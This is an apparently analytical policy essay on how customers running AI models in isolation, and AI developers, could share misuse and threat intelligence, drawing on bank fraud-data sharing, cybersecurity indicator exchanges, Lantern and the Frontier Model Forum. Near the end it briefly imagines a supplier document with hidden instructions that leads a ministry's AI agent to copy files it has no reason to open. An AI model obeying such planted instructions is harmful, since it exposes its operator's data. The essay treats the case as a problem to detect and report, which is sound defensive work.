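Apple paused the plan a month later and abandoned it in December 2022. Its privacy director, Erik Neuenschwander, largely adopted the critics' argument in an August 2023 letter replying to Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group. He wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. Pitz reproduces the letter in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Gardner maintained that the original design had made Apple a world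 leader in privacy, according to AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*.

Gardner's side has a strong point, since known abuse images can remain in accounts that nobody searches. The argument has moved to the courts. *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed one case in July and said that protecting children was a task for lawmakers. *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reports that another case, brought by West Virginia, will stay in state court.

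A hidden list on a company's AI system would raise the same objection. A developer, or a government pressuring it, could add the name of a journalist or an unannounced merger to a list of supposed malware indicators, and the customer could not read the entry. A customer such as a bank has more power than a phone owner because it can negotiate an audit or refuse the software, but its employees and the members of the public who use its chatbot can do neither.

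The customer is safer if it receives the result first, as Google's password users did, because it can see which of its items matched and question a strange match before the developer learns of it. However, a front company could ignore a match, just as it could ignore a Safety Case. Threshold reporting avoids a central list, but somebody still decides which kinds of item the software submits.

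## What banks have learned from sharing fraud data

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Suppose a drug trafficker has €900,000 to launder. Accomplices open accounts at three banks and pass the money around as wages, supplier invoices and consultancy fees until one accomplice uses it to buy a flat. Each bank sees a few ordinary payments, and only someone with all three sets of records could follow the money from start to finish. The insurer, the university and the shipping firm with the stolen keys are in much the same position.

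### How payments differ from prompts

A payment lists the sending and receiving accounts in a format that every bank can read. If the receiving bank becomes suspicious, it knows which banks to ask about where the money came from and where it went. A prompt contains no similar information linking it to other customers.

Most of the €900,000 also has to arrive somewhere, however many steps the launderer adds. By contrast, an attacker who splits a hacking project between three customers' models can combine the answers on a laptop that none of the customers can see.

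The law requires banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. In the United States, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial businesses filed 4.8 million of them that year, and government users searched its records more than 63 million times. The reports bring evidence from different banks together in one place, even if the banks never share it with each other. Organisations that run AI models have no comparable duty to report suspicious prompts.

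The reports support investigations more often than they start them. FinCEN already held at least one filing connected with the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, though some filings were routine reports of large cash payments. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. Developers' wider records seem to support AI cases in a similar way.

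Banks can also sometimes recover stolen money. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to a FinCEN rapid-response programme in fiscal 2025. FinCEN's partners froze half of that money, and $95.5 million went back to victims. Nobody can take back an answer a model has already given, so late detection helps less against AI misuse than against fraud.

Prompts reveal a user's purpose more often than payments do. Some propagandists, for example, told Claude who employed them. In most other respects banks have the easier task, so their results are probably better than what AI customers could achieve by sharing data.

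### What a wider view added in simulations

The benefit of sharing is hard to measure on real payments because nobody knows which ones were criminal. Europol, the EU's police agency, has estimated that authorities recover less than 2% of laundered money. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, therefore used artificial payments, so they knew which ones were criminal.

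The BIS Innovation Hub's Project Aurora, whose first phase ended in 2023, compared what a detector could find with data from one bank, from all of a country's banks, and from several countries. Finextra reports that it also tried collecting the data centrally, leaving it where it was, and mixing the two approaches. The Hub concluded that joint analysis found money-laundering networks more effectively than banks working alone. An improvement is unsurprising, since the project set out to find patterns that crossed banks and borders. The size of the improvement would depend on how closely the project's simulated criminals resembled real ones.

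*Project Hertha*, a later study by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, measured the gain. It simulated a year of payments in a country like Britain, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. The researchers added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. Each bank had full data on its own customers, including cash deposits and card payments. The payment system connecting the banks had data on every transfer it carried, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

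| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The percentages are the shares of criminal accounts that each detector found. Overall, the wider view added five percentage points, an improvement the BIS Innovation Hub calls "material, but small". More than half of the criminal accounts still went undetected. The wider view helped more with new types of scheme, and it doubled accuracy for some schemes that spread many accounts over many banks.

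The banks did so well alone partly because the researchers gave many criminal accounts warning signs of their own, such as large cash deposits or an abrupt change in behaviour, which a bank could spot without knowing about the other accounts. A typical bank could see very little of any network. About 1% of accounts were criminal, or roughly 18,000, which is nine per scheme and about one per bank if spread evenly over the eight banks. An AI campaign whose accounts lacked such warning signs would be harder to catch locally.

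Replacing their own fraud scores with the payment system's made the banks' detection worse. Taking the higher of the two scores worked better, but the best method was to feed the payment system's score into the bank's own detector, which learned from past investigations when to rely on it. A customer running an AI model in isolation could likewise use a developer's warnings as one input to a monitor that also has data on which employees work on fraud.

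Hertha also tested a detector that looked for unusual accounts without being trained on confirmed crimes. It found 6% of the criminal accounts, while a detector trained on past cases found 39%. More than nine in ten of the untrained detector's alarms were false. This is discouraging for any plan to pool data from isolated AI sites and search for anomalies before anyone has collected examples of misuse.

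The two BIS projects and Swift's federated trial used only artificial data. Evidence from real banks comes from their existing data-sharing arrangements, which have produced much less precise results.

### Voluntary sharing in the United States

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. Those that register with FinCEN get what FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* calls a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for what they share. A bank that sees a worrying transfer can ask the bank at the other end about it, but taking part is voluntary, so that bank can decline to answer.

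Use of the programme has grown quickly. FinCEN counted 17,384 suspicious activity reports that mentioned it in 2020. There were more than 26,400 in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), and more than 65,480 in fiscal 2025, though these were still only about 1.4% of all the reports filed that year.

Many members barely take part. Over 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned the programme in a report. Wipfli, an advisory firm that audits banks' controls, writes in *Data shows that your FinCEN filing is paying off* that clients commonly register and then never send or receive a request. The counts miss some useful exchanges, such as those that clear a customer and leave the bank with nothing to report, and may include others that added little. They also don't measure how many crimes the banks would otherwise have missed.

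One reason for the low use is doubt about whether the law covers fraud. The statute mentions money laundering and terrorism, and a bank that suspects a scam may not know whether anyone has laundered the proceeds. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced guidance that lets banks share information based on suspected fraud alone. The guidance lists what they may exchange, including transaction records, video footage, network addresses, device identifiers and warning signs such as a large transfer to a newly added payee. A bank still cannot reveal whether it has filed a suspicious activity report. In July the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation backed the wider use against fraud, according to Sidley's *Beyond AML*.

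It is unclear whether this will change banks' behaviour. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a US bank regulator and doubts that the guidance adds much. FinCEN (2020) had already told banks they needed only a reasonable basis to believe that the information related to possible laundering. Stipano also notes that no court has tested the protection and that a customer can always sue. A later administration could rewrite the guidance, so the banks want Congress to put fraud into the law.

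Under a neighbouring provision, section 314(a), police and other agencies give FinCEN the names of suspects, and FinCEN passes them to nearly 14,000 institutions, which search their records. In fiscal 2025, requests about 6,883 suspects produced 64,259 matches, or more than nine per suspect. An AI developer could copy this method, even for air-gapped customers, by sending a list of known malicious instructions with an update and asking only for the matches, but the search would find only instructions that someone had already identified as malicious.

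### COSMIC in Singapore

Singapore has a shared platform, COSMIC, that banks can use to ask each other about customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed it with six major commercial banks (DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered). COSMIC opened in April 2024, the same day a law took effect that sets out when and how banks may share information. MAS (2024) describes sharing as voluntary for now and limited to three risks in commercial banking, namely the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

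Linklaters' *MAS consults on FI-FI Information-Sharing Platform for AML/CFT* lists three ways members can use the platform: Request, Provide and Alert. A bank may request information about a customer whose behaviour shows enough warning signs to cross a threshold. If there are several signs and they cross a higher threshold, the bank should provide what it knows to other members without waiting to be asked. An alert puts the customer on a watchlist that other members can check. The Paypers reports that MAS sets the signs and thresholds in a private directive, presumably so that criminals cannot plan around them.

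This design can work when only one bank becomes suspicious. Suppose a launderer uses three of the banks and each has a one-in-five chance of becoming suspicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 49%, and that bank can then ask the other two. A system that waited for all three to report the same customer would succeed less than 1% of the time. Asking is practical for banks because the payment identifies the next bank in the chain. An insurer that found a stolen key in use would have to ask all the developer's other customers, or get the developer to ask them.

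In COSMIC's first year, shared information led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts, according to Singapore Law Watch. Banks also filed additional reports. According to Fintech News Singapore, the shared information helped them and MAS identify suspicious networks. This is better evidence than a simulation because the customers were real, but a bank's decision to close an account doesn't prove a crime. The six banks might also have closed some of those accounts without the shared information.

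Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs announced in May, in *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), that other major banks would join COSMIC and that members would be able to share information in significant cases of other kinds. MAS plans to complete the expansion within two years.

### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Under COSMIC's thresholds, a bank can share information only if it is already suspicious. If the trafficker's payments look ordinary at all three banks, none of them will ask the others about those payments. In 2020, the Dutch banks ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank tried to close this gap by founding Transaction Monitoring Netherlands. They replaced identifying details with codes and pooled the payments of their business customers, including those nobody suspected. When the joint system found an unusual chain of payments,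 it alerted the banks involved, and their own staff investigated.

The project had no dedicated law like Singapore's. The Dutch government proposed one that would have let banks jointly monitor all payments above €100, including those of private individuals. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority objected that this would allow mass surveillance by banks. In 2024, the European Union adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027. It lets banks share information through partnerships, but mainly about customers who already present a higher risk. Pooling everybody's payments did not fit these rules, and the banks cut the project back that year. Few figures on what the project found are public, so it is hard to tell how much detection the Netherlands gave up.

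The Dutch case matters for AI because the most useful records for finding an unknown attacker belong to people nobody suspects. If isolated customers submitted features of every prompt, the scheme would resemble the Dutch project more than COSMIC and could meet the same objection. Threshold reporting might be easier to defend, but it would still process data about innocent users.

Singapore may be moving towards pooling fraud data. MAS (2026) announced a trial in May that combines data from five banks to train models that detect scams. In November, Zaidi (2026) reported in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* that MAS would begin a study early the following year to plan a permanent industry-wide system.

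### What made sharing work or stall

The timing of legal rules seems to have mattered in all three countries. Singapore passed its act before the banks shared anything. The Dutch banks built their system while the rules were still unsettled. American banks had a law from the start, but for more than two decades its wording left them unsure whether it covered fraud. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that banks had also hesitated over which kinds of data the law covered, and that he thought the new list would help. A hospital's lawyers would probably want a similar list before letting anyone send a suspicious prompt to another organisation.

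Sharing is also easier when members describe suspicion in the same way. COSMIC gives every bank the same warning signs and thresholds, so a request from one means roughly the same as a request from another. AI customers have no such agreement, so a bank and a university might log different events and define misuse differently. A developer could fix part of this more easily than a banking regulator can, because it could ship the same logging software and misuse categories with every copy of its model.

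The sender of a warning needs to learn whether it was right. In Hertha's design, the payment system flags an account, and the bank investigates and reports the result back to improve later warnings. An air-gapped customer could report on paper whether each alarm was real. But banks worry that reporting outcomes could tip off suspects or breach confidentiality, and a defence agency would have stronger reasons not to report them.

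Small banks benefit least from sharing relative to the effort it takes. A bank with two compliance officers must register, learn the rules and answer questions about other banks' customers, perhaps without ever needing to ask one itself. This may be why so many section 314(b) members are inactive, although FinCEN's figures do not give the reasons. *Project Hertha* suggests automatic links between systems to reduce this work. Starting with six large banks, as Singapore did, avoids the problem at first, but a launderer can then move to one outside the group. AI customers vary just as widely in size, and an attacker would have good reason to prefer a small one, such as a clinic with no security team.

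### When suspicion follows a customer

Banks that share their suspicions can shut innocent people out of banking. An honest company that one bank wrongly rejects can normally try another. Suppose it applies to six banks, each of which wrongly rejects one honest applicant in a thousand. If the banks make their mistakes independently, all six will almost never reject the company. If each bank copies the others' rejections, the chance rises to about six in a thousand. The banks may also become overconfident, because six suspicions look like strong evidence even when five were copied from the first.

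The danger to innocent customers is greatest when banks share raw alerts. *Project Hertha* cites reports that up to 95% of the alerts from some banks' systems are false. If other banks closed accounts based on these alerts alone, 19 out of 20 closures could be mistakes.

McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains that a US bank may use shared information to decide whether to open or keep an account, and may receive a warning about someone who is not yet its customer. This helps banks guard against fraudsters who move from one bank to another, but a mistaken warning could also follow an honest person.

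Singapore has several safeguards that address the objection. The thresholds are meant to keep ordinary business off the platform, and the law requires banks to keep the information they share confidential. The original proposal also required a bank to ask the customer for an explanation as part of its assessment. Similarly, the new EU regulation requires a bank to make its own assessment of shared information before acting against a customer.

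These safeguards would work better if customers knew they were under suspicion. A MAS spokesperson told The Straits Times that telling people they were on the list could alert criminals and help them cover their tracks (*New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). That concern is reasonable, but a shopkeeper who gets a routine-looking question about an invoice may not realise that several banks could act on the answer, and cannot correct an entry that nobody has mentioned. MAS acknowledges that wider sharing risks "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers without good cause. It has announced how many accounts banks closed after using COSMIC, but that figure cannot be used to tell how many of those customers were innocent.

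Losing access to an AI model is usually less serious than losing a bank account, but the same mistakes could happen. A virologist whose legitimate questions set off a classifier at one institute might be denied access at others too, or lose a job. Customers can avoid much of this by sharing the attacker's instructions or the stolen key without naming the person who used them. If the attacker reuses either one, this protects the other customers nearly as well as sharing the name would.

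## Sharing threat intelligence, in cybersecurity and among AI developers

Cybersecurity teams have long shared warnings that describe an attack without naming a suspect. Sharing the fingerprint of a malicious file, or the address of the server that controls it, can protect other organisations even if the attacker is unknown. An isolated AI customer could join such an exchange without giving the developer access to its logs. The benefit is less certain, because the largest publicly audited exchange has a poor record.

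### From one hospital to the next

Suppose a hospital's security team finds malware on the server that runs its AI model. To warn others, an analyst records the file's fingerprint and the network address that the malware contacts, checks that neither belongs to something harmless, and removes any patient data. The analyst also decides who may see the warning. Many teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

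The analyst then writes the warning in STIX, a standard format that other organisations' software can read. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for, such as a file with a particular fingerprint, and the date from which the pattern applies. It can also have an expiry date, which matters for network addresses because an innocent company may be using the same address a month later.

The hospital sends the indicator over TAXII, a protocol for exchanging such records on the web. According to *Introduction to TAXII*, by the standards body OASIS, a server can keep a collection of indicators for recipients to request, or run a channel that pushes new ones to every subscriber. OASIS is responsible for both formats, which grew out of work by the US Department of Homeland Security, and it published version 2.1 of each in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

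The server may belong to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body for one industry, such as Health-ISAC for health care. The centre can remove the hospital's name before passing the warning on. Other members load the indicator into their firewalls and monitoring software. If one member's machine has contacted the same address, that member's security team gets an alert.

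Software can transmit threat intelligence in seconds, but people do most of the work before and after. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, Brown (2026) describes that work as examining the evidence, deciding what a company can responsibly share, and using other teams' findings. Brown's employer, the security company Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat intelligence. A hospital that finds one indicator a year is unlikely to have anyone who does this work routinely.

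These formats only partly fit AI misuse. STIX has built-in objects for files, network addresses and email messages, but none for prompts. Developers could agree on an extension for sharing the text of instructions that an attacker reuses. A pattern of behaviour across several conversations would be harder to share because most recipients have no software to search for it.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

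In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which government bodies, companies and foreign partners exchange indicators as soon as somebody submits them. The figures in the table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The figures include defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

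| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by half in 2021, but most of the volume disappeared a year later because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them. In a 2024 report, the inspector general said the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* gives the other main cause as CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting or keeping participants. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation did not know AIS existed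 until it did its own research.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform probably sent the same ones to both, and the yearly total counted them twice. Everyone else's contributions totaled about 1.5 million.

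The platform passes on data from its own customers, an approach that could also reach organisations that would never write an indicator themselves. For example, a company that installs AI models for hundreds of clinics could pass on data from them. But if that company left, the exchange would lose all the clinics.

The volume of shared intelligence is a poor measure of its usefulness. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines the findings of inspectors general across the US government. They judged that agencies generally shared information in good time, but they also found many problems. The Treasury's security centre received some information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Department of Commerce found that many AIS indicators had too little context to show whether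 they were still relevant. Energy officials described "information-sharing fatigue" among companies that received too many indicators.

CISA now attaches a score to each indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. Officials told DHS OIG that recipients were bothered more by the difficulty of finding indicators relevant to their industry than by the volume. Some security devices can store few extra indicators, so their owners prefer short lists specific to their sector.

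AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, but hardly anyone has measured whether it stops attacks. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten that replied, all private organisations, found the service useful. Participants who had stopped using it were presumably less likely to answer. The Department of Justice does not track how often shared information helps in a prosecution, and senior prosecutors could not recall using any as evidence.

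### What threat feeds have in common

Many organisations also use threat feeds, regularly updated lists of indicators that security companies sell or volunteers publish. One feed may not be enough, because different feeds often have few indicators in common. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bouwman and colleagues compared two paid services' indicators for 22 groups of attackers and found an overlap of only 2.5 to 4.0%. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) summarises a study by Li and colleagues of a wider range of feeds, which found that most shared no indicators and contained many false positives. Defenders respond by buying more feeds, and *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites an average of 7.7 providers per organisation.

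A small overlap may mean that each vendor sees very little of what an attacker uses. Suppose two vendors each find 1,000 of an attacker's indicators, and 40 are the same. If they searched independently, each found about 4% of the total, so the attacker has about 25,000. The true number is probably lower, because vendors watch different customers and regions, which makes them less likely to find the same indicators. Some indicators may also be wrong, and because two vendors' mistakes rarely match, they would inflate the estimate too.

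The same uncertainty affects *TIBlender* (2026), a system that looks for indicators in social media posts in several languages. Each of the six public feeds used for comparison lacked between 83.0 and 99.6% of the indicators *TIBlender* found. This could mean that the feeds miss many real threats or that many of the indicators from social media are worthless. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in a feed, *TIBlender* found 18.7% first.

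*Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which only 52% of respondents were satisfied with how quickly threat intelligence arrived, and 46% were unhappy that providers did not remove expired indicators.

Emeksiz and colleagues report more favourable results for public warnings. They studied 54 attacks on hospitals, power companies and other critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024, along with 12 cases in which a serious weakness became public but no attack followed. Security companies' research reports contained information related to 42 of the attacks. When these reports appeared no later than the attack, they typically appeared 24 days before it. Two types of source together covered 92.6% of the attacks.

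That figure overstates how often defenders get a warning, because the study left out attacks that had no public sign by the day they happened. Its coverage figures also count signs that appeared after the attack. Sector sharing centres barely feature in the results, presumably because they send most of their warnings privately to members. More usefully for a small security team, a few well-chosen sources did nearly as well as all ten together. The US vulnerability database, by contrast, had entries for 11 of the 12 cases in which nobody attacked.

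### Lantern

Sharing has worked better against child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 to let companies tell each other about accounts and material they had found. During the pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared information that Meta used to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. Few cybersecurity exchanges have documented a result that followed so directly from one member's tip. Meta did not need access to the rest of Mega's records to act on the information.

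According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions shared 983,602 signals that year. Most were web links (574,702) or hashes (369,230). Another 32,729 were keywords and prompts for generative AI, so companies already exchange at least some prompts as warning signs. Only 6,941 were pieces of account information, the type most likely to show that the same person is active on two services.

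These signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 links and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. That is about 77,000 of the more than 350,000 actions since the launch. Nearly half of all signals came in 2025, but only about a fifth of the actions did. The totals could mean that companies have become better at removing material before a signal arrives, or that the newer signals are less useful.

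Lantern's rules also address a problem seen in banking, where suspicion follows a person from one bank to another. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme when it had ten members, says a company should review a signal by hand and confirm a violation of its own policies before acting. BSR warns that companies need dedicated staff to use Lantern well. The programme could still help small companies most, because offenders move to services with weak moderation, and a small team can use signals to decide where to look first.

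AI misuse will rarely be as clear-cut as known abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere and have no innocent use. A request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from a thief or from the network's owner. A company that received the request as a signal would often need to know who sent it and why, and an isolated customer may be unwilling to share that.

### The 2015 law and its lapses

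A company that shares a threat indicator might reveal information about a customer, get a detail wrong, or be accused of colluding with competitors. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, over indicators they share with the government or each other. In return, they must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

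The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). After a second gap of a few days, the president signed a renewal on 3 February that ran until 30 September and also covered the earlier gaps (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap spending measure then extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). At the start of December 2026 the Act was still in force, but it was due to expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

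Most of the opposition comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he refuses a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the law to 2035. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January.

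The lapses offer a rough test of how much the law matters. Paubox quotes Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, as saying the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" either, though uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Both men work for established groups whose members know one another, and the first lapse lasted only six weeks. A hospital that has never shared anything, and whose lawyers are new to the law, is in a different position. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan.

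It is also unclear how much AI misuse the Act covers. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat concerns actions that could harm an information system or the data in it. A stolen API key or a document that hijacks an AI agent would probably qualify, but a prompt asking for help with invoice fraud or a dangerous biological virus probably would not, because neither is an attack on a computer. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but would like Congress to add terms for problems such as distillation attacks.

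### What AI developers tell each other

The main exchange between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats to models, including details of attackers and technical indicators; and models' dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving their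 monitoring or testing a model.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the results of its information sharing. Its *Progress Update* states that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and have used shared information to prepare guidance on prompts that could serve good or harmful ends. It does not give the number of reports, banned accounts or blocked attacks. Lantern publishes its counts without exposing anyone's secrets, so the Forum probably could too. Until it does, outsiders have only the members' word that the exchange has improved their safeguards.

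Ordinary fraud and propaganda also do not obviously fit any of the three categories, although they make up a large part of the misuse that developers describe in public. OpenAI did tip off Anthropic about the Kenyan propaganda operator, which shows that one developer's warning can expose misuse that another had missed. Neither company has said whether the tip went through the Forum.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three rivals were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. They have good reason to cooperate, since distillation threatens their businesses and a campaign that loses its accounts at one company can move to another. The largest campaign Anthropic has described, which it attributes to Alibaba, reached its recorded volume between May and July, after the cooperation had begun. Sharing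 information did not prevent this campaign, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it would otherwise have been larger.

Developers' public threat reports reach many more people, including customers who run models in isolation. But they arrive late. Anthropic's September report covered operations that the company had stopped as early as the previous December. A bank's security staff can use such a report to learn what to look for and search old logs, but it will seldom help them interrupt an attack. Attackers can read it too, so developers have a reason to leave out the details that would be most useful in a detection rule.

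OpenAI and ten other companies have signed an accord to exchange signals of online scams, such as fraudulent web addresses and impersonation patterns. They will use Google's Global Signal Exchange, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

Several proposals would bring in more organisations. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI sharing centre, modelled on the industry ISACs and led by the Department of Homeland Security. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an AI threat fusion centre, an office that would combine intelligence from many sources. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. An exchange outside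 the big developers' own group could suit people who run downloadable models, because they have no supplier to send them warnings.

### Why organisations hold back

An organisation can receive other members' warnings without sharing any of its own. This free-riding does little direct harm, since it takes nothing away from the other members, but an exchange has little to offer if nearly everyone does it. Lantern sets criteria for engagement and names the companies that do not yet contribute regularly, of which there were eight in 2025. The number of companies that met the criteria nearly doubled that year to 23. Naming companies may have helped, but the rise may also reflect the time new members need to get started.

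A developer has more leverage, because it can withhold updates from customers that never report. A reporting quota would be a mistake, since customers could meet it with useless reports. The Treasury already complains that vague and inaccurate reports can overwhelm the people who process them. Asking customers to search their records, as FinCEN does with its lists of suspects, would work better, provided they also had to report when they found nothing.

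Secrecy is harder to deal with. A bank that reports an attack admits that somebody got in, which could alarm its customers or lead to a lawsuit. A sharing centre can withhold the bank's name, as CISA does in AIS. That protects one hospital among hundreds, but if only three banks in a country run a particular model on their own machines, their competitors can probably guess who sent the report. Members also have to trust every recipient, and one could be a front company. Limiting the most sensitive indicators to customers the developer has checked carefully would reduce this risk but leave small, unfamiliar customers less well protected.

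The Department of Justice told the inspectors general that some companies believe sharing might raise antitrust issues. Rivals who meet to discuss threats could also discuss prices or agree to shut out a customer. The Frontier Model Forum addresses this by limiting both what members share and what they may do with it. Lantern also reduces the risk by requiring each company to reach its own decision, because a joint decision to refuse service is much riskier legally than several separate ones. Neither approach requires companies to exchange customer lists, prices or product plans.

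The Forum is more concerned about legal duties to report incidents, which it distinguishes from companies voluntarily sharing early and uncertain findings. If telling a colleague at another company about a strange pattern could trigger a formal report to a regulator, lawyers will advise staff to say nothing. The Department of Justice has similarly seen companies worry that cooperating with law enforcement will have regulatory consequences.

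That fear is reasonable, and a law can address it by making the duty to report depend on what happened, so that sharing a finding neither creates the duty nor removes it. The fear does not justify a blanket exemption for anything a company has shared, which would let the company avoid a report by telling its competitors first. The Forum represents companies that would have to file such reports, so it has an interest in keeping the duties narrow. The banks' record also suggests that legal duties produce information that voluntary sharing does not. American financial businesses file millions of suspicious activity reports a year because they must, while AIS lost most of its volume when one voluntary contributor left.

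### What an isolated customer could receive and send

Receiving warnings is the easy part of sharing threat intelligence for an isolated deployment. A hospital with an air-gapped model can have new indicators brought in on a drive with its other updates, or receive them through a one-way link. It needs only a small selection, mainly malicious files, hijacking instructions and known jailbreaks, since network addresses are of little use behind an air gap. The developer is the obvious one to choose them, because it knows the model and, if it belongs to the Forum, hears from its rivals. The Forum allows members to use shared information to improve safeguards and monitoring, so a member could presumably turn a rival's finding into a detection rule for its customers without passing on the finding itself.

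People have to do three things before a report can go out. Suppose an AI agent at a ministry reads a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions, then tries to copy files it has no reason to open. Someone has to notice the attempt in the log. Someone with enough experience has to recognise it as an attack rather than a fault, and extract the instructions that caused it. A security officer then has to confirm that the text reveals nothing secret and approve its release.

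American agencies have struggled with each of these steps even on connected networks. Some told CISA that they lacked the maturity to produce indicators useful to others, and some were reluctant to spend staff time preparing internal findings for outsiders. Sharing from classified systems has been harder still. The Departments of Commerce and Justice could not transfer indicators from classified sources to unclassified systems, where they could have helped block attacks. When other agencies declassified information for the Treasury, it often arrived without context. CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a few infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, because it concluded that the cost was greater than any likely benefit. A defence agency with an isolated AI system would probably contribute very little.

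Sharing reports can help even when each site is unlikely to send one. Suppose, for illustration, that a tampered update reaches ten sealed sites. At each one, staff have a 30% chance of noticing the attack, a 50% chance of identifying it correctly if they notice, and a 60% chance of then getting approval to report it. Each site therefore has a 9% chance of sending a report. The chance that at least one site sends a report is 61%, and one good report is enough for the developer to warn the other nine. The developer would need at least two reports to tell from the reports alone that the attack had spread, and the chance of getting them is only 23%.

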